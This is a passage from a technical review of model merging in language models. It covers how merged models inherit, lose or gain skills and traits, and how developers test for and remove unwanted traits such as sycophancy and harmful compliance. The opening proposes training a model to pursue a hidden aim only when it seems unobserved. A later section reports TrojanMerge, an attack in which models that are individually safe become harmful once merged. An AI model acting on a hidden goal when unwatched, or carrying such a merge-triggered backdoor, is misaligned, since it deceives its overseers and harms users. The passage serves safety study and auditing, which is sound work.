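None of these experiments merged models that schemed or had been trained to imitate scheming, and researchers may not have published such an experiment. To test this directly, they could train a model to pursue a hidden aim only when the situation suggests that nobody is watching. They could train this behaviour into either the shared starting model or a single branch, then merge the branches at the same mixing weights. They would need to vary the situations that suggest a lack of oversight, because a single fixed cue would only test another backdoor.

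## Effects that the branches do not predict

The simplest way to forecast a merged model's score on a test is to average its branches' scores, weighted by their shares in the merge. In *A Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals*, Sigrist and Waldis (2025) merged the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B with its mathematics or coding version. On standard tests, the best merged models mostly scored between their two source models, while models merged using TIES, or DARE with TIES, often scored below both.

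Sigrist and Waldis also trained simple classifiers to detect linguistic properties from the models' last-layer activations. Some merged models carried more information about word and sentence structure than either source model, and this measure correlated only weakly with the test scores. A merge can therefore change a model internally in ways that do not show up in ordinary tests.

Merged models can differ from a simple blend of their branches. They can lack an ability that joint training would have produced, lose skills that the branches had, or succeed at tasks that every branch failed.

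### An ability that only joint training produced

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, take an activation vector v from the model under study and add it to the oracle's own activation h at a placeholder token, after rescaling it to the length of h:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖.

The oracle then receives an ordinary question, such as whether the text is positive. Karvonen and colleagues trained oracles on yes/no classification, on questions about a model's system prompt and on predicting nearby text. They tested the oracles on a game that none of this training covered. Other researchers had fine-tuned models to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it, and the oracle had to name the word from those models' activations.

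Zhou and Rodolà compared three released oracles based on Qwen3-8B: one branch trained on classification, another on system-prompt questions, and a joint oracle trained on both. They counted only prompts on which the base model did not already reveal the word. Neither branch named more than 9.5% of the words, while the joint oracle named 23.7%. Merges of the two branches, including weighted sums and TIES, named between 6.2% and 12.6%. The best merge had 53% of the joint oracle's success rate at this game but 84% of its classification ability, measured above chance.

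The branches' scores predicted the merges' scores fairly well here, and the best merge scored slightly higher than either branch. But the branches' scores did not indicate how well joint training would do. The joint oracle probably also saw more examples, which may account for part of its lead. In a controlled test, Karvonen and colleagues found that more varied training data and more of it both improved their oracles. The percentages also depend on the set-up. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) reports 46.6% on the same game under different conditions.

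To explain the gap, Zhou and Rodolà looked for the weighted sum of the branches' task vectors that comes closest to the joint oracle's:

minimise ‖τ_joint − aτ_A − bτ_B‖² over a and b.

The best weighted sum reproduced 37% of the joint task vector's squared norm on Qwen3-8B and 30% on Gemma-2-9B. Giving each weight matrix its own coefficients a and b raised these figures only to 40% and 33%. The branches' task vectors were nearly orthogonal, with cosine similarities of 0.08 and 0.04, so they did not cancel each other. The rest of the joint update lay in directions that no weighted average of the branches can produce.

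Zhou and Rodolà then tested the two parts on Qwen3-8B. The model named 9.7% of the words with only the part within reach and none with only the remainder. Gradually adding the remainder back to the first part raised the score almost linearly to 23.7%, so the full ability needed both parts.

The 37% figure is weaker evidence than the scores because two runs on the same data can differ almost as much as runs on two different tasks. The highest cosine similarity that Nikolich and colleagues measured between seeds was 0.36, and even then one run reproduces only 13% of another's squared norm. A weighted sum could therefore miss most of one joint update and still, in principle, have the same ability.

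The paper also reports a cosine of −0.43 between the remainder of its least-squares fit and the classification branch, but a least-squares remainder must be orthogonal to both branches. If the 37% comes from this fit, the fit was not the best one, and the branches could reproduce at least 49% of the squared norm. This problem does not affect the direct comparison of 12.6% with 23.7%.

Joint training does not always beat merging. In *LoRA Soups* (Prabhakar, Li and colleagues, 2024), merging separately trained adapters with optimised weights worked 12% better on mathematical word problems than training on mixed data. Those problems combine skills that the branches already had, which may be why merging was enough.

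### What predicts lost skills

Some merges lose much more than dilution would suggest, like Lee and colleagues' merge of a mathematics and a coding specialist. The researchers found a warning sign in how much the branches disagree about each weight. After rescaling the K task vectors to equal length, they compute the variance of the changes:

I = (1/K) Σ τₖ² − ((1/K) Σ τₖ)².

If one branch changes a weight by +0.004 and another changes it by −0.002, the average change is 0.001 and the standard deviation, √I, is 0.003. The risk score for a merge is c√(I/K), where I is averaged over the weights and c is the factor that multiplies the averaged task vector.

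Seven of the 22 merges fell far below their base model. A threshold on the score flagged five of these and none of the 15 harmless merges. The researchers then fixed the threshold and correctly predicted in advance the outcomes of 12 of 14 new merges. The score is computed from the weights alone. It can help predict a general collapse, but not which behaviour will suffer.

A merged model can also fail to switch between its branches' behaviours. *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models* (2026) describes merging a specialist that reasons at length with one that answers directly. The merged model was supposed to choose between the two behaviours based on a signal in the prompt, but it collapsed into a single mode. Training each branch on a mixture of the objectives reduced the problem.

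In *Demystifying Mergeability*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) searched more widely for predictors. They fine-tuned CLIP separately on 20 image classification tasks, which gave 190 pairs of branches, and merged every pair under five rules. Before each merge, they measured 28 properties of the pair, such as the distance between the task vectors. They then fitted a linear formula to predict how much of the branches' accuracy the merge would keep, and tested it on pairs involving a task left out of the fitting.

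The correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.45 to 0.70, depending on the merging rule and the size of the CLIP model, so the formula explains roughly a fifth to a half of the variation. The most consistent predictor was the distance between the branches' loss gradients, measured on ten images per task. Pairs with similar gradients merged better under every rule. Other properties mattered for some rules and not for others, so a pair that merges well by averaging may fail under TIES. The study measured only the accuracy of image classifiers.

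Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Will it Merge?*, attribute more of a merge's outcome to the branch itself. They trained a separate Llama-3.2-3B adapter for each of 639 facts and merged each adapter repeatedly with randomly chosen others. A fact survived more often if the base model had already given the correct answer nearly as much probability as its top answer. The adapters that always survived did so almost regardless of their partners. Zhou and colleagues object that this result comes from adapters and mainly one merging method. The partners also taught unrelated facts, so they were unlikely to counteract the fact being tested.

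The result about prior knowledge fits the log-odds model, in which a behaviour that the starting model almost shows needs only a small increase in log-odds to appear. If dispositions work the same way, a branch's flattery should be more likely to survive merging when the starting model already tends to agree with users. Testing the starting model as well as the branches would then improve predictions of the merged model's behaviour.

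### Reinforcement learning merges with smaller losses

The branches' training method also affects how far scores fall after merging. Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Enough Is as Good as a Feast*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on five tasks: mathematics, code, instruction following, logic puzzles and ranking. For each task, they made one branch by supervised fine-tuning and another by reinforcement learning, then merged pairs of branches trained by the same method. The table shows how far the merged models' average score fell below that of the separate branches.

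| Merging rule | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 26% | 17% |
| Task arithmetic | 22% | 8% |
| TIES | 23% | 7% |
| DARE with TIES | 23% | 7% |

The paper gives losses of 18% to 22% for the fine-tuned branches because it lists their average score as 61.5, but the five scores average 65.1. Correcting this average makes the advantage of reinforcement learning larger. Under plain averaging, most of the remaining loss came from logic puzzles, where the score fell from 85.2 to 37.8. The advantage also appeared with two other reinforcement learning algorithms and with models of 3 and 24 billion weights.

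Reinforcement learning changed the weights much less than supervised fine-tuning did. For mathematics, the task vector had a length of 0.78 after reinforcement learning and 6.50 after supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on the model's own answers gave a length of 2.36, so part of the difference comes from the source of the answers. Ren and colleagues add that the training signal in reinforcement learning shrinks as the model's answers improve, whereas supervised fine-tuning keeps changing the weights. Learning from bad answers as well as good ones also helped, since branches trained without the bad ones lost more when merged.

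Random weight changes as large as those from merging hardly affected either kind of branch, but the changes from another fine-tuned task caused clear damage, so size alone does not explain the effect. The fine-tuned branches seem to have changed the same parts of the network in incompatible ways.

Ren and colleagues measured only skills, but the same properties could help an unwanted habit learned in reinforcement learning survive a merge.

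### Training a branch for longer

Developers usually stop training a branch when its loss on held-out examples is lowest. Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, tested whether this is also the best time to merge it. They trained adapters for mathematics, code, instruction following, multilingual questions and safety on Qwen 3.5 models with 0.8, 2 and 4 billion weights. They saved each adapter at eight points, from 0.25 to 5 times the usual training time, and merged all five at each point.

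The best training duration depended on the merging rule. With the largest model, plain averaging solved 64.8% of mathematics problems after a quarter of the usual time and 20.3% after five times as long. TIES started at 60.3% and peaked at 66.7% after three times as long. Kozodoi and colleagues suggest that TIES filters out much of the noise that overtraining adds. Earlier work on other models found that overtraining also hurts TIES, so the result may depend on the adapters and the training schedule.

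Refusal of harmful requests did not always follow the same pattern. The columns show training time as a multiple of the usual stopping point.

| Model and rule | 0.25× | 1× | 3× | 5× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion weights, average | 24.0% | 25.5% | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| 4 billion weights, TIES | 51.5% | 53.5% | 68.5% | 64.0% |
| 2 billion weights, average | 5.0% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 3.0% |
| 2 billion weights, TIES | 35.0% | 36.0% | 16.5% | 23.5% |

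Kozodoi and colleagues conclude that TIES preserves refusal best when the branches are overtrained, which holds for the largest model but not the middle one. In the middle model, three of the four skills peaked under TIES at three times the usual training duration, where refusal was lowest. Choosing the duration by skill scores would have cut refusals by more than half.

### Gains beyond every branch

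*Model Merging to Evolution* (2026) describes an evolutionary search that starts from a set of specialist models and produces a merged model. The merged model correctly answered 13.95% of the questions that every starting specialist had got wrong on ARC-C, a multiple-choice science test, and 2.26% of those on MATH, a set of competition problems.

Chance could explain the larger figure. A random guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so almost any new model would get some of these questions right. Lucky guesses are rarer in MATH, but if the models' answers vary between attempts, the specialists might also have solved 2% on a second try. Giving them that second try would make the comparison fair.

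Choosing the best result afterwards can also make a merge appear to outperform the specialists it combines. In Kozodoi and colleagues' largest model, the task arithmetic merge averaged 62.3 over the four skills, while the specialists averaged 59.2 on their own subjects. But the 62.3 comes from choosing the best training duration for each skill after the results were known. At the usual stopping point, the merge scored 58.2.

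Some gains probably have real causes. A merge can weaken a flaw that stops a specialist from using abilities it already has. *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a geometry problem that a mathematics specialist failed in every attempt. In the failed attempt shown, it reached a contradiction and then repeated one sentence until it stopped. A model that fused this specialist with others solved the problem in three of four attempts. The fusion had left out the specialist's looping answers, so the fused model may have succeeded more because it lost the looping than because it gained mathematical ability.

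Different branches can also each supply part of a solution. In other cases, several small shifts in the same direction can add up, as may have happened with abstention in *K2-Horizon*.

### Whether unwanted traits do the same

These mechanisms could also affect unwanted traits, but there is little direct evidence. When Zhou and Rodolà merged two misaligned adapters, broad misalignment never rose above the weighted average of the two. This is good evidence that linear merges of such adapters don't automatically amplify misalignment, but it doesn't cover merging rules that keep every branch's changes at full strength.

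Researchers have documented losses of wanted safety behaviour more clearly than accidental gains in unwanted traits. For example, harm grading nearly vanished in Choudhary and colleagues' merges. The closest example of an accidental gain is that most of Hu and colleagues' merges scored slightly higher on hazardous knowledge, but that is a capability rather than a disposition.

An attacker can design models that are safe individually but harmful once merged. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) presents TrojanMerge, an attack that does this by hiding components in the models. The merged models gave harmful responses in up to 85.4% of cases.

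Even if merging only averages logits, two branches that refuse in different words could produce a merged model that complies with a harmful request. As in the earlier example with three replies, averaging could lower the logits of both refusals and leave a harmful reply as the most likely one. Ordinary branches with similar training would probably share much of their refusal wording, so this is less likely to happen by accident.

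The attack proves that testing branches separately cannot guarantee a safe merge, but it does not show how often harm arises by accident. Merging sound branches could produce a harmful disposition that nobody planned, though there is no well-measured example of this.

Unwanted traits that only joint training produces are also hypothetical. The oracle experiments suggest that merging would mostly not create such traits, if they exist. Fine-tuning the merged model on all the domains together could still create them, so a developer who does this would need to retest the model afterwards.

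## Testing a merged model for inherited traits and removing them

A developer needs to test the merged model's behaviour directly, because its skill scores and tests of its branches aren't enough to infer its dispositions. If the behavioural tests reveal an unwanted trait, the developer can edit the weights, train the model further or rebuild the merge.

### The same tests on every model

It makes sense to test the branches first, because a trait that only one branch has is strongest there and takes the fewest trials to find. The shared starting model and the merged model then need the same tests, with the same system prompt, sampling settings and judge. If the merged model flatters users in 10% of its answers, one branch may flatter often or all of them occasionally, and only the other models' results can show which. Zhou and Rodolà conclude that an audit of one branch describes the merged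 model only if the other branches share the audited behaviour. The collinearity check that exposed Rio 3.5 can also show whether two downloaded branches are closely related, in which case the traits they share would count twice.

Harmful behaviour in one field can remain after broad misalignment has gone, so each trait needs one test in the field where a branch may have learned it and another outside that field. The two tests should differ only in field, like the matched questions that Zhou and Rodolà fixed before generating any answers. They also warn against using one narrow test for all branches. If an adapter was trained on bad financial advice, medical questions measure how far its behaviour has spread, not how much of the original behaviour remains.

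Traits sometimes don't show up on ordinary prompts. *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control* (Perin, Boscaini and colleagues, 2026) scored Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for "evil" answers. The model scored 0 on ordinary prompts and 95.4 when a system prompt encouraged the trait. Prompts that encourage a trait can therefore reveal a difference between two models that both score 0 on ordinary prompts.

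A merged model can also pass a safety test because it is broken. *LED-Merging* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025) left out safety scores for some merged models that no longer followed instructions, since a model that answers nothing looks safe. Skill and coherence tests guard against this mistake. The safety tests should cover several behaviours, because Choudhary and colleagues found that a merged model can keep refusing requests but lose its ability to grade harm.

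### Varying the mixture and leaving branches out

The next step is to repeat the tests at several mixing weights, as Hu and colleagues did. A test at only one mixing weight can't show how close the merge is to a point where a trait fades or returns sharply.

Raising α, even above 1, also makes a lone trait easier to see. Sun, Baek and Kim (2025), in *Personality Vector*, fine-tuned models to show high or low levels of five personality traits, then added the resulting task vectors to the original model with α as high as 2. The traits kept getting stronger as α rose above 1. Agreeableness ranged from 1.1 to 4.9 on a five-point scale, while the ability to follow instructions stayed stable. A developer could amplify a suspect branch's task vector in the same way to look for traits too weak to notice at normal strength, though the study did not try this.

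To find a trait's source, the developer can rebuild the merge with one branch left out. Suppose an equal merge of five branches contains one with log-odds of +10 for some behaviour, while the other four and the starting model are at −4. The merged model is at −1.2 and shows the behaviour in 23% of answers. Leaving out the carrier lowers the rate to 1.8%. Leaving out one of the others raises it to 38%, because the carrier's share grows from a fifth to a quarter. Putting the starting model in the missing branch's place avoids this side effect:

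θ₋ₖ = θ₀ + Σ αᵢτᵢ, summed over every branch except k.

When the developer leaves one branch out of the merge, the trait's rate stays at 23% unless that branch carries the trait. If no single omission removes the trait, several branches may carry it, or the starting model may. With TIES or RAM, the developer must rerun the whole merging rule after each omission, because each branch affects how the rule treats the other branches' changes.

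Ma, Liu and colleagues merged the same Llama-3 models in pairs and all together. Their results allow a rough trial of the method, although they did not set out to trace a trait. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the instruction-tuned model gave harmful answers 21.5% of the time, the mathematics model 42.0% and the coding model 61.3%. The table shows the rates after merging. Model Stock is another averaging rule.

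| Rule | All three models | Coding model left out | Mathematics model left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 32.0% | 26.5% | 38.0% |
| TIES | 41.3% | 35.8% | 45.0% |
| Model Stock | 23.3% | 36.0% | 17.3% |
| LED-Merging | 20.8% | 21.0% | 14.8% |

The coding model appears to be the source under task arithmetic and TIES, as its own rate would suggest, but the mathematics model appears to be the source under the other two rules. A branch's influence can therefore depend on the merging rule, so a leave-one-out test should use the rule that produced the actual merge. This evidence is weak because the researchers tuned the rules' settings by grid search, so the merges may differ in more than the missing model. The published rates are also all multiples of 0.25%, which suggests 400 requests per model, and a difference of 5 or 6 points could be noise in a sample of that size.

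A related test works on layers instead of branches. *Beyond Parameter Arithmetic* (2026) restores selected layers of a merged model to the base model's weights and measures how its safety scores change. Most restorations lowered the scores, so the safety gains from that merge did not depend on a single layer. The same test could show which layers carry an unwanted trait.

### How many trials a test needs

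If a behaviour occurs in a share p of answers, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent trials is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance,

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

| Rate of the behaviour | Trials for a 95% chance of seeing it | Chance of seeing it in 300 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | almost 100% |
| 1% | 299 | 95% |
| 0.2% | 1,497 | 45% |
| 0.05% | 5,990 | 14% |

Suppose a branch shows a behaviour in 1% of answers and the merged model shows it in 0.2%. In a test of 300 trials, the branch will almost certainly show the behaviour at least once, but the merged model probably won't show it at all. A developer who runs the same test on both may wrongly conclude that merging removed the trait.

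A rate of 0.2% still matters in a model with many users. T-Tech's model receives 116 million requests a month. If one in a hundred of those could trigger the behaviour, it would appear about 2,300 times a month.

A test without a single case only sets an upper limit on the rate. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile*, note that zero cases in 20 trials are compatible with a rate of up to 16%. With the roughly 1,400 answers per setting in Zhou and Rodolà's main experiments, the limit would be about 0.2% if the answers were independent. But those answers respond to only eight questions, and answers to the same question tend to be alike. If m answers share each question and have a correlation of r, the effective number of trials is

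n / (1 + (m − 1)r).

With 175 answers per question and an illustrative correlation of 0.05 between answers to the same question, 1,400 answers give about as much information as 144 independent ones, and the limit rises to 2%. Adding questions would help more than collecting more answers to the same ones.

Tracing a rare trait takes more trials than detecting it. If leaving out a branch lowers a rate from 0.2% to 0.05%, a developer needs about 8,700 answers from each model for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. If the rates are 10% and 2%, about 130 are enough, so searching for the source at a higher α takes fewer answers. For a trait that depends on one choice of word, such as the name a model gives itself, the developer can read the word's probability directly and avoid most of the sampling. Sampling will not reveal a triggered behaviour if the prompts never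 contain the trigger.

### Mixing in layers from a safe model

Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, repair assistants that have become more willing to answer harmful requests after fine-tuning on a harmless task. Their method needs a second adapter, trained on harmful prompts with safe answers. It treats each layer separately:

1. Subtract the base model's weights from the original assistant's. The difference, V, stands for what safety training changed, though it includes the rest of post-training too.
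2. Compare the fine-tuned update, ΔW, with its image under VVᵀ: ρ = cos(ΔW, VVᵀΔW).
3. If ρ is below a threshold, usually about 0.7, replace the update with αΔW + (1 − α)ΔW_safe. Otherwise leave it alone.

Values of α between 0.6 and 0.9 worked best, so the safe adapter needed only a small share. The table shows results for two models fine-tuned on school mathematics. It also includes two alternatives from the same study: adding 2,500 safety examples to the fine-tuning data, and subtracting the weight changes of a model trained on harmful answers.

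| Version | Llama-3.1-8B: mathematics / harmful answers | Qwen-2.5-7B: mathematics / harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 73.8% / 11.3% | 54.6% / 14.2% |
| Fine-tuned | 78.2% / 28.3% | 77.0% / 22.1% |
| Safety examples added | 77.4% / 12.5% | 77.8% / 12.5% |
| Harmful changes subtracted | 74.2% / 11.9% | 56.3% / 18.3% |
| SafeMERGE | 78.5% / 8.8% | 78.4% / 10.1% |

Models repaired with SafeMERGE gave the fewest harmful answers and kept the gain in mathematics. The safe adapter took at most 2,500 examples to train and can be reused for other tasks. The merge runs on an ordinary processor. Adding safety examples to the training data worked nearly as well, but this has to be done before or during fine-tuning. The study did not test jailbreaks or whether the repaired models refused harmless requests more often.

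The score in step 2 can't distinguish an update that undoes the safety changes from one that strengthens them, because reversing the sign of ΔW leaves ρ the same. This conflicts with Djuhera and colleagues' interpretation of a low ρ as a sign that an update is unrelated or opposed to the safety changes. If the makers of an uncensored branch had reversed those changes directly, SafeMERGE might leave that branch's layers unchanged. The experiments covered only harmless fine-tuning tasks and one fine-tuned model at a time. Before merging several branches, a developer could repair each one separately.

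### Separating conflicting updates

LED-Merging tries to protect safety during the merge itself. The name stands for "location, election, disjoint":

1. Location: for each branch, use example prompts from its task to score every weight θⱼ by the average size of θⱼ · ∂L/∂θⱼ, where L is the loss. Do this in both the branch and the base model.
2. Election: select the weights that rank in the top share in both models.
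3. Disjoint: discard any weight selected for more than one branch.

The merged model is θ₀ + Σ λᵢ(mᵢ ⊙ τᵢ). The mask mᵢ is 1 for the weights that are still selected for branch i and 0 for all others, and λᵢ is a tuned factor.

The three-model Llama merge gave harmful answers to 20.8% of requests, compared with 32.0% for task arithmetic, but solved only 52.4% of school mathematics problems. Before merging, the mathematics model solved 79.0% and the instruction-tuned model 81.1%. Most of the other merging rules that produced usable answers scored no higher than about 53%, so much of the loss came from merging itself.

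An experiment with Mistral-7B shows more clearly how much mathematical ability the third step can remove. When an instruction-tuned model was merged with a mathematics model, adding the step reduced the rate of harmful answers from 63.0% to 16.0%, but it also reduced the share of mathematics problems solved from 72.9% to 50.3%. The instruction-tuned model alone solved 50.2%, so the safer merge kept almost none of the mathematics model's gain on this test. It kept about a quarter of the gain on a harder one.

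LED-Merging requires no training, but it needs gradients on example data for every task and a search for good settings. It protects behaviours that the developer has examples of. Whether an unnoticed trait in one branch survives merging depends on whether the weights that produce it happen to matter for that branch's examples.

### Subtracting the trait

A developer who can train a model to show a trait can subtract the resulting task vector, τ_T, from the merged model:

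θ_edited = θ − λτ_T.

In a linear merge that gives one branch weight α, subtracting the scaled trait vector λτ_T from that branch before merging has the same effect as subtracting αλτ_T from the merged model. If merging has already diluted the trait, subtracting the full λτ_T from the merged model could overshoot.

Sun, Baek and Kim subtracted each of their ten personality vectors at full strength. Subtracting the vector for high extraversion lowered the model's extraversion score from 2.80 to 1.35. Subtracting the vector for low extraversion should have raised the score, but it fell slightly, to 2.75. The paper describes trait scores as rising when low-trait vectors are subtracted, yet the scores fell for all ten vectors. The edited models also inserted remarks that an AI has no feelings. The researchers explain that each vector contains general conversational habits as well as its trait,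 so subtracting it makes the model worse at natural conversation. A lower trait score after subtraction can therefore reflect that damage instead of a change in the trait.

Perin and colleagues compared three ways of building the vector. The first was an ordinary task vector. The second, contrastive weight steering, takes the difference between two models trained to behave in opposite ways, which should cancel what they have in common. Their own method needs no training. It averages a layer's internal values over answers with and without the trait, and the difference, scaled to length 1, gives a direction s. For a weight matrix W = Σσᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ with average input μ, the edit is

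ΔW = s (Σ sign(μᵀvᵢ) σᵢvᵢ)ᵀ.

Applying ΔW to the average input gives a positive multiple of s, so subtracting ΔW pushes the layer's output away from the trait. The table gives trait scores for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct under prompts that encourage each trait, followed by accuracy on school mathematics.

| Trait | Unedited | Task vector | Contrastive | Training-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | 95.4 / 77.1% | 8.6 / 75.9% | 1.6 / 77.2% | 0.5 / 76.7% |
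| Hallucination | 97.5 / 77.1% | 26.0 / 75.6% | 3.3 / 0.3% | 1.9 / 78.5% |
| Sycophancy | 92.1 / 77.1% | 32.3 / 76.7% | 24.9 / 77.6% | 14.6 / 77.0% |

Most of the edits reduced accuracy only slightly, but one destroyed the model's ability to do mathematics. The damage would have been easy to miss on a test of general knowledge, where the score fell only from 68.3 to 64.2. The edit strengths came from experiments on adding each trait and had not been tuned for subtracting it, so a weaker edit might have avoided the collapse.

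The edits also changed untargeted traits. Subtracting the training-free hallucination vector lowered the evil score to 26.2 and the sycophancy score to 50.6. These changes were welcome, but an edit could also make other traits worse. Subtracting all three ordinary task vectors together cut mathematics accuracy to 32.9% and suppressed hallucination less than subtracting the hallucination task vector alone. All these tests used ordinary assistants whose system prompts encouraged the trait. A trait that a branch has learned and passed on to a merged model may be harder to remove. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that, in synthetic tasks, pushing a model's internal values along a single direction could induce misalignment but only partly reverse it.

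Subtraction can do more damage in models that carry out long tasks, where small errors build up. Wang, Guo and colleagues subtracted the task vectors of ten skills, one at a time, from a model that controls a simulated robot. This failed to remove three skills, and removing two others ruined everything else the robot could do. After each of the remaining five was removed, the robot never succeeded at it in 20 new trials, but kept only 52% of its performance on the other skills on average. Removing several skills together soon disabled the robot completely. In one follow-up test, it relearned a removed skill quickly, which suggests that subtraction had hidden the skill without erasing it.

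### What each remedy requires the developer to know

| Remedy | What the developer must know | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracting a trait vector | The trait, well enough to produce examples of it | Damage to skills and other traits |
| SafeMERGE | That refusal has weakened | Training a safe adapter |
| LED-Merging | Which behaviours to protect, with examples | Lost skills, gradient calculations |
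| Further training | The trait if the training targets it, otherwise nothing | Computing power, possible new traits |
| Dropping a branch | Which branch to suspect | The branch's skills |

SafeMERGE and LED-Merging target harmful answers, so neither would remove flattery or test gaming without new examples and a new definition of what counts as safe. Only general further training can remove a trait that nobody has identified, and only if the new examples happen to cover the situations where it appears. K2-Horizon's final fine-tuning nearly eliminated its terminal loops, but training on that scale is expensive and can introduce traits from the models that generated the examples.

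Leaving the suspected branch out of the merge is the most dependable way to remove a trait that only one branch carries, and it doesn't require knowing which weights cause the trait. A developer who needs the branch's skills can lower its mixing weight, which weakens those skills somewhat, or correct the branch and merge again, much as T-Tech corrected its specialists before merging them. If the trait came from the shared starting model, the developer must train against it or return to an earlier starting point.
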